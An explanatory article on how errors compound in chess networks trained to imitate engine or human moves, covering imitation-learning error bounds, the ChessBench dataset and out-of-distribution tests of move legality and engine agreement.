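# Compounding errors in game networks trained to imitate moves

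## How a network learns a game by predicting moves

Chess and Go have far too many possible continuations for any player to work through them all. Most strong programs deal with this by searching, which means they try a move, try the replies, and compare the positions that result. A neural network can also play without search, by taking the position as input and producing a number for every move in a single pass. One way to train such a network is to collect millions of recorded positions, pair each with the move an expert chose there, and adjust the network until it predicts those moves. The network doesn't have to play any games while it learns. When it does play, its own moves help determine which positions come next, and these may not resemble the recorded ones.

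A policy network takes a position and gives a probability to each move. Its last layer produces one raw score per move, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. A value network instead takes a position and estimates the outcome of the game.

Behavior cloning means training a policy to predict the expert's move in positions from recorded games, and the result is a move-imitation network. Suppose the expert played move *a* in position *s*, and write π(*a* | *s*) for the probability the network gives to that move. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, derives the usual loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

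loss = −ln π(*a* | *s*)

The loss is about 0.1 if the network gave the expert's move a probability of 0.9, 0.7 if it gave 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01. Training averages the loss over a small random batch of positions, computes how each parameter affects that average, and shifts all the parameters slightly to lower it. The logarithm comes from the probability that the network would have chosen every move in the record. That probability is a product over all the recorded moves, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The product is correct only if the position-move pairs are independent, and Santana points out that this ignores the connection between consecutive moves of the same game.

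The loss also doesn't depend on how bad a wrong move is. Putting probability on a move almost as good as the expert's raises the loss exactly as much as putting the same probability on a move that loses the queen.

### Three training signals

The label for a position can be the move the human played. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) introduced Maia, which learned this way from games on Lichess, a free chess website with a public archive. Its successor, Maia-3, from *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), picks the human's move in 57.1% of test positions. Networks like these copy people's errors along with their good moves. Their makers want this because the aim is to play like a person of a given strength.

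For a strong network, a better source of labels is an engine, a program that plays chess very well, usually by search. Stockfish, the best-known engine, scores positions in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) and uses alpha-beta search, which skips lines of play that cannot change its choice of move.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish 16 to build the ChessBench dataset, the main example from here on. They downloaded 10 million games played on Lichess in February 2023, extracted every position and discarded duplicates, which left about 530 million. Stockfish then spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position. A typical position has around 30 legal moves, so it took about a second and a half. The whole job would have taken a single process 8,864 days.

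For every move, Stockfish's score became a win percentage, by the formula

win % = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

so that an advantage of one pawn is worth 59% and an advantage of three pawns 75%. The dataset holds 15.3 billion of these move values. The move with the highest value in a position is the engine's best move there.

ChessBench therefore offers two kinds of engine label. The first is the engine's best move, regardless of what the human in the game played. Training on it uses the loss above, and Ruoss and colleagues call this "behavioral cloning". The second is the engine's value, either for a position or for a move in that position. For this label, they divided the range from 0 to 100% into 128 equal bins and trained the network to predict the right bin. A network that predicts move values rates every legal move and plays the one with the highest value. A network that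 predicts position values rates the position after each legal move and plays the move that leaves the opponent worst off. Values show how much worse the other moves are, which a best-move label leaves out, and on ChessBench the value-trained networks outplayed the one trained on best moves.

Whichever engine label a network learns from, the positions in ChessBench come from games people played on Lichess, and Stockfish supplied only the labels.

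### Puzzle accuracy and Elo

A chess puzzle is a position with one clearly correct continuation. In Lichess puzzles, any other move would make the player's position considerably worse, except that any checkmate is accepted. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) reports that solutions in its main puzzle set averaged between three and four moves. Puzzle accuracy is the percentage of puzzles a network solves. Ruoss and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved only if the network produced the entire sequence of moves. Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, which is impressive for a program that does no search. But every puzzle starts from a position that someone else supplies, so puzzle accuracy is a poor measure of how the network would play in positions it reaches by itself,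 or how it copes twenty moves after a mistake.

Elo ratings come from whole games. The formula in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* turns the ratings of players A and B into an expected score for A, where a win counts 1 and a draw counts half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

A lead of 400 rating points means odds of 10 to 1, which Lichess explains as an expected score of 10/11, or about 91%. A lead of 200 points gives roughly 75%. The formula uses only rating differences, so ratings are meaningful only among players who have played each other or are linked through common opponents.

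In blitz (games with a few minutes per player), the 270-million-parameter network reached a Lichess rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, when it played only humans, and 2299 when it played mainly other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Humans and programs rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be on the same scale. Humans resign lost games while programs play on, and the network is sometimes slow to finish off a won position. Programs may also punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely than humans do. Only this last reason directly concerns blunders, and the ratings alone don't show how much of the gap it explains.

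### The positions a policy brings about

When a policy plays many games, some positions turn up often at a given move number, some rarely, and most never. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) define the distribution of states a policy π induces, written here as d(π), as the average of these frequencies over all the time steps of a run. In chess, d(π) also depends on the opponent, who makes half the moves.

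A move-imitation network should do well on the positions in d(π), where π is the network itself. Its training set instead follows the players whose games went into the records:

- training makes the average loss small over positions from d(recorded players);
- good play needs the average loss to be small over positions from d(π).

The second average is hard to minimize directly because π appears in it twice. The network chooses the moves, and those moves determine which positions the average runs over, so adjusting the network also changes the positions it is tested on. In the general setting of Ross and colleagues, the learner can sample d(π) only by running the policy.

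Covariate shift is the difference between the positions a network was trained on and the positions that come up when it plays. ("Covariate" is a statistical term for an input.) The best move in any particular position stays the same, but how often each position comes up changes. Santana describes how an imperfect move leads to a position that the training data hardly covered, where the network is less accurate and its next move may take it further from that data. Errors compound in this way, and in the worst case their expected total grows with the square of the game's length.

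ChessBench doesn't follow its players' distribution exactly, because it discards duplicate positions. Opening positions recur constantly in real games but appear only once each in ChessBench. Ruoss and colleagues tested the effect of this difference by training a small network on positions from a million games. The network solved 83.3% of puzzles when training drew every position equally often, but 49.9% when it drew positions as often as they occur in real games. Both runs used the same pool of positions and the same labels, so the frequencies alone made the difference. They think the natural frequencies probably give the network less variety to learn from. Matching the recorded players' distribution exactly is therefore not something to aim for.

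### Four ways into unfamiliar positions

In Chess960, also called Fischer random chess, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, which gives 959 starting positions besides the standard one. Nearly all the rules of movement are the same as in standard chess. But if a network's training data contains only ordinary games, it includes few positions like these, so a Chess960 game can be unfamiliar to the network before the first move.

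The network's own errors can also lead it into unfamiliar positions. In one game from Ruoss and colleagues' paper, their network took a pawn on the edge of the board with a bishop, the opponent advanced a pawn and won the bishop, and the network went on to lose. How unfamiliar such a position is depends on the training data. Amateurs on Lichess often lose pieces, so ChessBench presumably contains plenty of positions with a bishop missing. A collection of grandmaster games would have fewer, and a network trained on it might have learned much less about how to play after the same mistake.

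An opponent's odd move can also lead to positions unlike those in the training games, even if the network has made no mistake. Beginners play moves that strong players would never consider, and a program that picks legal moves at random plays far stranger ones. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, use random play to produce such positions because it follows the rules of chess but differs sharply from human play.

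Finally, an opponent may seek out the network's weaknesses. A network that always plays its top-rated move will repeat itself, so anyone who beats it once can try the same moves again. Ruoss and colleagues added a little randomness to their network's first five moves to prevent simple versions of this, but could not rule out that opponents might find weaknesses through repeated play. The network may handle most of the unfamiliar positions a beginner stumbles into, but high average accuracy is little protection against an opponent who picks the positions where it fails.

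### Unseen positions and positions off the distribution

A network meets positions missing from its training data in nearly every game, but an unfamiliar position doesn't in itself mean the network is in trouble. With thirty legal moves a turn, ten turns allow almost 600 trillion sequences, about a million times the number of positions in ChessBench. Many of those sequences lead to the same positions and people would never play most of them, but the possibilities still soon exceed what any database can hold. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) cites an estimate of roughly 10^43 chess positions in all.

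Recorded games overlap mostly in their openings. In the grandmaster collections behind *Mixture of Masters* (2026), only 3.5% of move sequences still match another game's by move 30, though positions overlap somewhat more because different move orders can reach the same position. When Ruoss and colleagues drew test positions from Lichess games of the following month, 14.7% also appeared in their largest training set, mostly from very early in the game. Monroe and colleagues used a test set for Maia-3 that leaves out the first ten moves of each game because a network can easily memorize them.

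So the other 85% of those test positions were unseen, but they still came from the training distribution, because the same kind of players produced them in the same way, and they have the same kinds of pawn structures and piece placements. A network that has learned anything general should cope with them, and the strong play of the ChessBench networks shows that it can. Test accuracy on such positions measures this ability, not play under d(π).

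Removing every position of a certain kind from the training data can create test positions that are clearly off the distribution. Mészáros and colleagues removed from ChessBench every position that only pawn promotion could produce, such as a board with three white queens or with two white bishops on squares of the same color. This took out about 2.5 million of 528 million positions, and such boards had probability zero in the remaining data.

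Whether a position is new to a model is usually a matter of degree. Pleiss and colleagues grade positions by how much relevant material the model's training data is likely to contain. Their three groups are positions that occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games, positions absent from that database that arise after each side makes ten random moves, and positions with the pieces placed at random. Positions in the second group are new but still look something like chess.

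Walker and Lyons trained networks on 10 million Lichess games to reconstruct the board from a list of moves. Accuracy on new human games largely stopped improving at about 18 million parameters. The different network designs were still clearly distinguishable on random games of the same lengths at about 43 million parameters, the largest size tested. Keeping track of a board is easier than choosing a move, so these figures don't carry over to playing strength. But they show that a network can have weaknesses that are missed when it is tested on unseen human games and only appear when the distribution changes.

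In self-play, a program learns without recorded games by playing against itself. The open-source engine Leela Chess Zero, for example, chooses each move by Monte Carlo tree search, which uses the network's outputs to decide which lines to explore. The network then learns to predict, for positions from these games, how often the search visited each move and who won (*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, 2025).

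## How errors add up over a game

Santana's statement that errors can grow with the square of a game's length goes back to Ross and Bagnell's *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Given how often a policy differs from the expert in positions the expert reaches, their theorem bounds how much worse than the expert the policy can do when it plays by itself.

### The quadratic bound

Suppose a task lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Write J(π) for the expected total cost of a policy π, and π* for the expert. Let ε be the average fraction of steps on which π would choose a different action from the expert, in states the expert reaches. Then

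J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Syed and Schapire prove a closely related result in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*. Their argument is short, and it is simplest for two deterministic policies.

1. Let the expert carry out the task, and note at every step whether π would have chosen differently. The chance of a difference varies from step to step, but over the T steps these chances add up to Tε.
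2. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. So the chance of any difference during the run is at most Tε.
3. In a run without a difference, π would have done exactly what the expert did. Such runs are equally likely under both policies and cost the same.
4. Any extra cost must come from the other runs, which have a total probability of at most Tε. A run costs at most T, so the extra cost is at most Tε × T = T²ε.

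One factor of T is there because the policy can make an error at any step, and the other because a single error can spoil every step that follows. The proof has to assume the worst about those later steps, because ε covers only states the expert reaches, and an error may take the policy outside them.

This count is a little too high. An error at step t can't affect earlier steps, so it spoils at most T − t + 1 steps. If the chance of a difference is ε at every step, the total is at most εT(T + 1)/2. This is about half the original bound, but it still grows with the square of T.

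### Kääriäinen's example

Ross and colleagues cite an example by Matti Kääriäinen in which errors accumulate this fast. The task is to predict each label in a sequence, either 0 or 1, from the current input and the previous label. During training the predictor receives the correct previous label, but when it runs on its own it uses its previous prediction.

Here is a simple problem of this kind. At each step a symbol arrives that either flips the label or leaves it alone, and the predictor misreads a random fraction ε of the symbols. Given the correct previous label, it is wrong with probability ε. Left to itself, it gets every label wrong after one misreading, until a second misreading happens to put it right again. The label at step t is wrong if the number of misreadings so far is odd, which has probability (1 − (1 − 2ε)^t)/2. Adding this up over all T steps gives

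expected errors = T/2 − [(1 − 2ε) − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)] / (4ε)

This formula appears in a reply to *What is the right form of modularity in structured prediction?*, a post on a machine learning blog. With 40 steps and ε at 1%, the predictor gets 6.4 labels wrong on average, compared with 0.4 if it always had the correct previous label. For small Tε, the formula is close to εT²/2, which agrees with the tighter count above. For long sequences, it approaches T/2 because errors increasingly cancel. The T²ε bound keeps growing, and it is uninformative once ε exceeds 1/T because no run can have more than T errors.

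The predictor can't recover because its input contains the mistake and nothing marks it as one. A chess network, however, still receives the true position after a blunder, so it can play the best moves from then on if it has learned to find them.

### Errors on the network's own positions

Ross and colleagues prove a second bound, in which ε is the error rate in states that π itself reaches, the distribution d(π). It also uses recoverability, written u, which is the most that one wrong move can cost if the expert plays every move after it:

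J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

The proof hands control from the expert to the policy one step at a time. Let J(k) be the expected cost when π plays the first k steps and the expert plays the rest. Then J(0) is the expert's cost, J(T) is the policy's, and the difference between them is a sum of T small changes:

J(π) − J(π*) = [J(1) − J(0)] + [J(2) − J(1)] + … + [J(T) − J(T − 1)]

J(k − 1) and J(k) differ only in who chooses the action at step k: the expert in J(k − 1) and π in J(k). In both cases π plays the first k − 1 steps, so the states at step k follow the same distribution, which is the policy's own. The expert plays all the steps after k. If π and the expert choose different actions at step k, the extra cost is at most u, and otherwise there is none. Each change from J(k − 1) to J(k) is therefore at most u times the chance that π differs from the expert at that step, and the T changes add up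 to at most uTε.

The recoverability u is small when the expert can repair a mistake quickly. A skilled driver who takes over a car drifting toward the edge of the road needs only a few seconds to bring it back, however long the journey is, so the bound grows only in proportion to T. But if one error ruins everything after it, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again.

The two bounds use the same symbol for different error rates. Behavior cloning directly lowers only the first. Lowering the second requires asking the expert what it would do in states the policy has reached, as DAgger does.

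### What the bounds mean for chess

Under Elo scoring, the total payoff of a chess game is between 0 and 1 however long the game lasts. In the last step of the first proof, a run in which the network's move differs from the expert's can therefore lower the payoff by at most 1 instead of T. The network's expected score is then at most Hε below the expert's, where H is the number of moves the network makes. The argument treats the opponent's replies as part of the environment, which works if the opponent responds to a position the same way whether it faces the network or the expert. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) give the general bound in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* as RHε up to a constant, where R is the largest possible total payoff.

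So the quadratic growth disappears in chess because there is only one point to lose. The remaining bound, Hε, is still useless if ε is the rate at which the network differs from the engine's best move. That rate was about 43% in one of Ruoss and colleagues' tests on ChessBench, which makes Hε about 17 points over 40 moves. For a game of that length, the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/40, or 2.5%. The 43% figure also isn't the right value for ε, since the theorem defines ε on positions Stockfish would reach in its own games and ChessBench takes its positions from games between people.

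Most of these differences probably have little effect on the result. Syed and Schapire describe an extreme case, an optimal expert that picks at random between two equally good actions in every state. A policy that always takes the first action will differ from this expert half the time but perform just as well. Similarly, chess positions often offer several moves of nearly equal value, and a network that picks the second best of them loses little.

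The blunder rate is more informative, and the second proof shows how to use it. Up to the point where u comes in, that proof is exact: the network's shortfall equals the sum of what its moves lose on average, if the loss of a move is the drop in expected score when the engine plays on from there. Let b be the share of the network's moves that are blunders, each costing at most 1, and let m be the average loss per move from everything else. Then

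shortfall ≤ Hb + Hm

With 40 moves and a 1% blunder rate, the first term is 0.4. The second term adds another 0.2 if the remaining errors lose an average of half a percentage point per move.

The first bound doesn't allow this substitution, because even a harmless difference takes the game to a position the engine would not have reached, and the first proof doesn't limit what happens after that. The blunder rate has to be measured in games the network plays. A low rate on recorded positions is encouraging, but it doesn't give a bound.

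In the worst case, a chess player can't recover from a single mistake. A player who is a queen ahead can overlook a mate in one, and no expert can rescue the game afterwards. Because one move can turn a win into a loss, u equals the full payoff of 1 and uHε becomes Hε, the same expression as for behavior cloning. Asking the expert then gives no better worst-case guarantee than not asking. It could still lower the error rate on the network's own positions. Also, u is a maximum over all the positions the network might reach, and in many of them a mistake does much less harm. In a game that is already lost, for example, another blunder doesn't change the result.

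### A worked example with invented rates

The rates in this example are invented. Suppose a network makes 40 moves in a game and 1% of its moves are blunders, meaning moves that lower the expected score by at least 0.2. If blunders are independent, the chance of a game without one is 0.99^40, or about 67%. About 33% of games contain at least one blunder, and the average is 0.40 blunders per game.

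Now suppose the rate rises to 5% after the first blunder and stays there. The share of games with a blunder is still 33%, because the rate doesn't change until the first one. On average, 6.9 moves are left after the first blunder, counting games without a blunder as zero. At 5%, those moves add an average of 0.345 blunders per game to the 0.331 from first blunders, for a total of about 0.68.

| Moves | Rate after the first blunder | Games with at least one | Games with two or more | Average per game |
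|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1% | 33% | 6% | 0.40 |
| 40 | 5% | 33% | 20% | 0.68 |
| 80 | 1% | 55% | 19% | 0.80 |
| 80 | 5% | 55% | 44% | 1.79 |

Doubling a game's length doubles the average number of blunders if the blunder rate is constant, but multiplies it by about 2.6 if the rate rises. In the extreme case that the quadratic bound allows, every move after the first blunder is also a blunder, and a 40-move game contains 7.2 blunders on average.

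How much compounding errors affect the result depends on the opponent. A very strong opponent may need only the first blunder to win, so later ones hardly change the score. Weaker opponents also blunder, which gives the network chances to recover, so its later errors lower its score too. A network can therefore have a serious compounding problem that barely affects its results against strong engines.

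### A guarantee that doesn't grow with the length of the game

Foster and colleagues reopened the question for behavior cloning with the logarithmic loss, the one most move-imitation networks use. Their main result is about an expert that always chooses the same action in the same state. The training data are n complete runs by that expert, and training finds the policy with the lowest loss. Above all, they assume that the policy class Π, which is the set of all policies the network could represent with some setting of its parameters, contains the expert. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

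shortfall ≤ 8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. The length H doesn't appear.

The proof counts errors per game instead of per move. Let ρ be the chance that the policy and the expert differ at least once in a game. Their games are identical up to the first difference, so ρ is the same whichever of them is playing. This avoids the usual problem of moving from positions the expert reaches to those the network reaches. Games without a difference have the same payoff, so the shortfall is at most Rρ. The logarithmic loss suits this way of counting because it comes from the probability of reproducing every recorded move. Minimizing it fits whole games by maximum likelihood and, by standard results, ρ then shrinks in proportion to ln|Π|/n.

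This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell, since ρ is still at most Hε. The older analysis bounded the error per move by about ln|Π|/n and then multiplied by H. Foster and colleagues showed that, under their assumptions, the error per game is itself at most about ln|Π|/n.

Chess networks also meet the condition that the same parameters choose every move. With a separate policy for each move number, ln|Π| would grow in proportion to H. If the expert sometimes randomizes, the shortfall shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n, but for a fixed total payoff it still doesn't depend on H. This case applies to networks like Maia, because different people play different moves in the same position.

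The theorem is much more useful for showing how the error changes with the length of the game than for estimating its size, because the bound is far too loose for a large network. A network with 270 million parameters of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 4.3 billion possible settings, and the natural logarithm of that is about 3 billion. Even with 10 million games played by Stockfish itself, this crude count gives a shortfall of up to 2,400 points per game.

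Foster and colleagues gave their imitators the same architecture as the expert, which guaranteed that some setting of the weights would reproduce the expert, and trained them from new random weights. They rescaled the rewards to keep the expert's average score the same for every run length. In Walker2d, a simulation of a walking figure, the imitators fell short of the expert by about the same amount in runs of 50 steps as in runs of 500. In the Atari game BeamRider, the shortfall shrank slightly as runs got longer, perhaps because longer runs contain more examples.

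In two other tasks, the shortfall grew with the length of the task. One required a small language model to close a series of brackets in the right order, and the other was a driving game with obstacles, where the shortfall grew only slightly. The paper attributes this growth to longer versions of these tasks needing a more complex expert. Its rough measure of complexity is the size of the expert's weights, which grew considerably for the brackets and only a little for the driving game. The explanation is plausible, but this evidence for it is indirect. None of the four tasks has an opponent, and in all of them the expert is a network of the same kind as the imitator.

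### When the network can't represent the engine

Stockfish searches, and can follow a forcing line for as many moves as its time allows, whereas a policy network does a fixed amount of computation for every position. Very likely no setting of the network's parameters reproduces all of Stockfish's choices. The 43% disagreement doesn't prove this, because too little data or training could also cause it. But if even the best possible network agrees with Stockfish only 57% of the time, and agreement is independent from move to move, it will match all 40 moves of a game about once in six billion games. Under a theory that compares whole games, the network is then almost as far from Stockfish as possible, even if it plays very well.

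Foster and colleagues briefly discuss policy classes that don't contain the expert, which theorists call misspecified. If training only counts the moves where the policy differs from the expert, the bound includes the lowest error rate any policy in the class can reach, multiplied by RH, so it again depends on the game's length H. With the logarithmic loss, the bound can stay independent of H, but only under a stricter measure of closeness to the expert. That measure fails completely if the nearest policy gives zero probability to something the expert does.

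*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies the misspecified case. It measures a squared distance between the trained policy's distribution over games and the expert's, and divides this by the same distance for the best policy in the class. With the logarithmic loss, this ratio can grow in proportion to H, and in the worst case it has no limit. Part of the reason is that the loss itself has no upper limit. A policy that is almost always right but gives zero probability to one rare expert move has an infinite loss, so training will select a policy that is worse overall but gives that move some probability.

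Changing the loss helps only up to a point. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no method built from separate losses for each step can avoid a ratio proportional to H in the worst case, even with perfect knowledge of the expert's probabilities. The proof also covers some methods that train on the learner's own states. The penalty in payoff is smaller, about the square root of H, or 6 for a 40-move game. In their worst case, the best policy's squared distance from the expert is only 2^−H, which for 40 moves is less than one part in a trillion, and 40 times that is still negligible. They leave open whether a more realistic example exists.

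The ratio stays constant for a method that compares policies on entire runs, so recorded games contain enough information to avoid the problem in principle. But the method has to test each candidate policy against every other policy in the class, which is impractical for a large network.

Other work tries to avoid the assumption. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls it impractical and studies experts outside the class. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) cites a 2025 proof that a local search method limits the spread of errors better than behavior cloning does in this setting, if the learner can restart from states in the expert's data. A chess program can do this easily because it can set up any position.

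### When asking the expert provably helps

If the class contains the expert, asking the expert about the states the learner reaches may not help. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two states and two actions in which no algorithm, with or without such queries, beats the rate that log-loss behavior cloning achieves, even though the expert can recover easily from any mistake. Queries therefore have no general advantage, but the same paper gives several problems where they do help.

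One of these problems has only two steps. The expert picks its first action at random from a complicated distribution that takes a lot of data to learn, but a bad first action is easy to repair on the second step. A learner with only recorded runs has to master the first action, because the records don't show how to repair a bad one. A learner that can query the expert takes bad first actions itself and learns from the expert how to repair them.

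In another example, the expert reveals the value of every action in the states the learner visits. This can be far more useful than learning only the expert's preferred action, but adding the same values to recorded runs doesn't help. ChessBench is like the recorded runs, since it has plenty of values but only for positions people reached. However, the example is artificial, and the values did help on ChessBench.

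Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, study how the worst-case shortfall changes when the learner knows exactly how actions change the state. Without this knowledge, and when the payoff can be as large as H, the shortfall grows with H², even if the learner can query the expert. With it, the growth falls to H^1.5, because the learner can plan a way back from its mistakes. For problems with three states, an optimal expert and a payoff only at the end, the shortfall no longer depends on H. A chess program knows the rules, though not the opponent's replies, and it has a near-optimal expert and a payoff only at the end. This resemblance is encouraging, but the bounds for known rules generally grow with the number of states, which is enormous in chess.

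*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for queries. In its model, the expert available for training is a noisy version of the one the learner wants to match. At each step, the noisy expert follows the clean one with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution. Learning from recorded runs requires an amount of data that, in the worst case, grows like (1 − η)^−H, where H is the number of steps. Over 40 steps, that is a factor of about 7,500 with 20% noise and about 1.5 with 1% noise.

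The exponent is easy to understand if a single slip takes the run permanently off the clean expert's path. With 20% noise, only one 40-step run in 7,500 stays on the path to the end, so the records contain almost no information about what the clean expert does late in the task. A learner that can ask questions reaches those late states itself and asks there. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of runs such a learner needs grows no faster than H². If the clean expert never randomizes and the noise is neither too frequent nor too concentrated on one action, the number doesn't depend on H.

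In experiments on sums in modular arithmetic and school math problems, training on the learner's own outputs did much better than behavior cloning when the teacher was noisy, and about as well when the teacher was clean.

Human games fit this picture reasonably well if we treat a person as a stronger player who sometimes slips. A fast engine fits it less well. Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per move makes errors that a longer search would correct, but it is likely to repeat the same error whenever it sees the same position, so querying it again won't average the error out. The theorem also assumes that the class contains the clean expert, so it doesn't solve the problem of representing Stockfish.

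*Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026) tested several kinds of expert on an optimization problem with uncertain future events. DAgger clearly improved on training with a fixed dataset mainly when the expert had full information, which the learner lacked and so could not fully copy the expert. With the other experts, DAgger gained little. The parallel with chess is loose, because Stockfish sees the same board as the network and its advantage is extra computation.

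## Play from unfamiliar positions

The bounds on compounding errors assume the worst about positions outside the training distribution. To find out how a network actually plays there, researchers can give it a kind of position its training data lacked and see which move it chooses. In the main test of this kind on a move-imitation network, Mészáros and colleagues trained a 270-million-parameter transformer, the type of network used in language models, on ChessBench's best-move labels.

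The positions removed from the data had extra pieces or a player with two bishops on the same color of square, which only pawn promotion can produce. Positions just before a promotion stayed in, so the network could learn to promote a pawn without ever training on a board with two white queens. In its own games of standard chess, 0.29% of the positions it faced were of the removed kind.

The network chooses among 1,968 moves, which include every move a piece could make on some board, so it can choose one that is illegal in the current position. Mészáros and colleagues tested it on several kinds of boards, with about 1,000 of each kind. The least natural kind has two kings, two to four white rooks and three to fifteen white knights on random squares, with White to move. They recorded how often the network's move was legal and how often it was among the best moves found by Stockfish 17 at a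 search depth of 20 half-moves.

| Positions | Legal | Stockfish's best move | In its top three | In its top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 87.2% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% | 79.5% | 94.2% |
| Puzzles of the removed kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% | 84.8% | 92.9% |
| Extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 39.5% | 43.1% |
| Same-color bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 45.5% | 50.5% |
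| Chess960 starts | 96.5% | 22.7% | 52.2% | 88.8% |
| Other shuffled starts | 97.0% | 22.8% | 49.9% | 84.6% |
| Knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 3.7% | 13.8% |

### Knowing the rules

The network mostly makes legal moves, even on boards unlike any in its data. On the unfamiliar puzzles, it made four illegal moves in 1,000, each time by moving a pinned piece, one that was shielding its king from attack. It made a legal move on the other 338 boards that had a pinned piece. It couldn't do this just by memorizing which moves go with which boards, so it must have learned something general about how the pieces move.

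Even a low rate of illegal moves adds up over a game. In tournament games, 99.92% of the network's moves were legal in standard chess and 99.36% in Chess960. If illegal moves occur independently, about 3% of 40-move standard games and 23% of 40-move Chess960 games would contain at least one. Chess programs usually avoid the problem by considering only legal moves, as Ruoss and colleagues did when their networks played. The legality rate is therefore evidence of what a network has learned, but it reveals little about how strong a program built on it would be.

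Following the rules is harder for a network that receives a list of moves and has to work out the board. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 such networks and tested whether an opponent playing only legal moves could provoke illegal replies. An opponent that moved at random succeeded in 82% of attempts against a network trained on 500,000 high-quality games, but in only 11% against one trained on 16 million Lichess games. An opponent that looked for the move most likely to cause an illegal reply succeeded 97% of the time against a network trained on 10 million random games. None of the 24 networks was fully reliable. Some of these failures may come from losing track of the pieces, which can't happen to a network that sees the board.

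The amount of data could explain much of the difference between the first two of those networks. The same problem affects Tang's (2026) experiment in *Generalization or Memorization*, which trained small networks on positions and best moves. One network learned from 13.3 million puzzle positions and gave legal moves on 98.5% of checkmate puzzles. Another learned from 54,681 positions in Stockfish's games and did so on 28.3%. The first network trained on about 240 times as many positions, though Tang takes the result as evidence that the kind of training position matters most.

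### Why agreement with the engine misleads

*Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, the 2026 version of Mészáros and colleagues' study, concludes that the network's strategic reasoning is more limited than its command of the rules. The rates of agreement with Stockfish seem to support this, since they fall much further than the legality rates. But the agreement rates are hard to interpret, because a move that differs from Stockfish's choice may be just as good.

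Different versions of Stockfish often choose different moves in ordinary positions. On 100 such test positions, Stockfish 17 at depth 20 chose the move in the ChessBench label, which came from Stockfish 16 with less time, in only 63 cases. The network's 56.3% on ordinary positions is not far below that rate. On puzzles, where only one move is good, Stockfish 17 found the first move of the solution more than 99% of the time. When several moves tie for the highest value, the ChessBench label is an arbitrary choice among them, so chess skill doesn't help a network predict it.

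At most 20 first moves are legal from a shuffled start, and Stockfish and the network rarely advance a pawn by a single square, which leaves about 12 realistic choices. A program that picked among these at random would choose Stockfish's best move about 8% of the time and one of its top ten about 83% of the time. The network chose the best move 22.7% of the time, nearly three times the rate expected by chance, but its 88.8% for the top ten is only about six percentage points above chance.

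Many of these first moves probably make little difference to the result. According to *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025), Stockfish rates the 960 starting positions at an average of 0.33 pawns in White's favor, compared with 0.28 for the standard one. Both advantages correspond to a win percentage of about 53% for White, so the shuffled starts are, on average, about as balanced as the standard one.

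The network seems to have carried over some habits from standard chess. It advanced the c- or d-pawn two squares in 75% of the Chess960 starting positions where its move was legal, while Stockfish did so in 28%. This could be a serious weakness or a harmless preference, and the agreement rate would be the same either way.

On the boards with extra pieces, the network's 30.5% match rate with Stockfish is weaker than it looks, because many boards offered few choices. The player had at most two legal moves in 181 of the 1,000 boards, and random legal moves would match Stockfish at least 14% of the time. But the rate can also understate how well the network played, because a player with three queens can usually win in many ways, and a different way from Stockfish's is just as good. The top-ten rate covers only the 543 boards with at least ten legal moves, so it isn't directly comparable with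 the best-move rate.

White has about 65 legal moves on average on the knights-and-rooks boards, by a rough count. Random moves would match Stockfish's best move about 1.5% of the time and its top ten about 15%, and the network does no better. Mészáros and colleagues conclude that it failed to adapt to these boards, and it does seem to have no useful preference among the moves. But White is so far ahead that almost any move keeps a winning position, so the 2.0% match rate doesn't show that the network is giving up winning positions.

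The table's rows are also hard to compare because each uses different boards. Agreement rates would differ between puzzles, openings and endgames with three queens even for a network trained on plenty of each kind. A cleaner test would train a second network on the unfiltered data and give both networks the same boards. The difference between their agreement rates would measure the effect of the missing positions.

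### Measuring lost winning chances

A better measure is how much a move lowers the player's winning chances. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026) defines this loss as the win probability after Stockfish's move minus the win probability after the network's move, using the same conversion from centipawns as ChessBench. The loss is large for blunders but close to zero for harmless disagreements with Stockfish.

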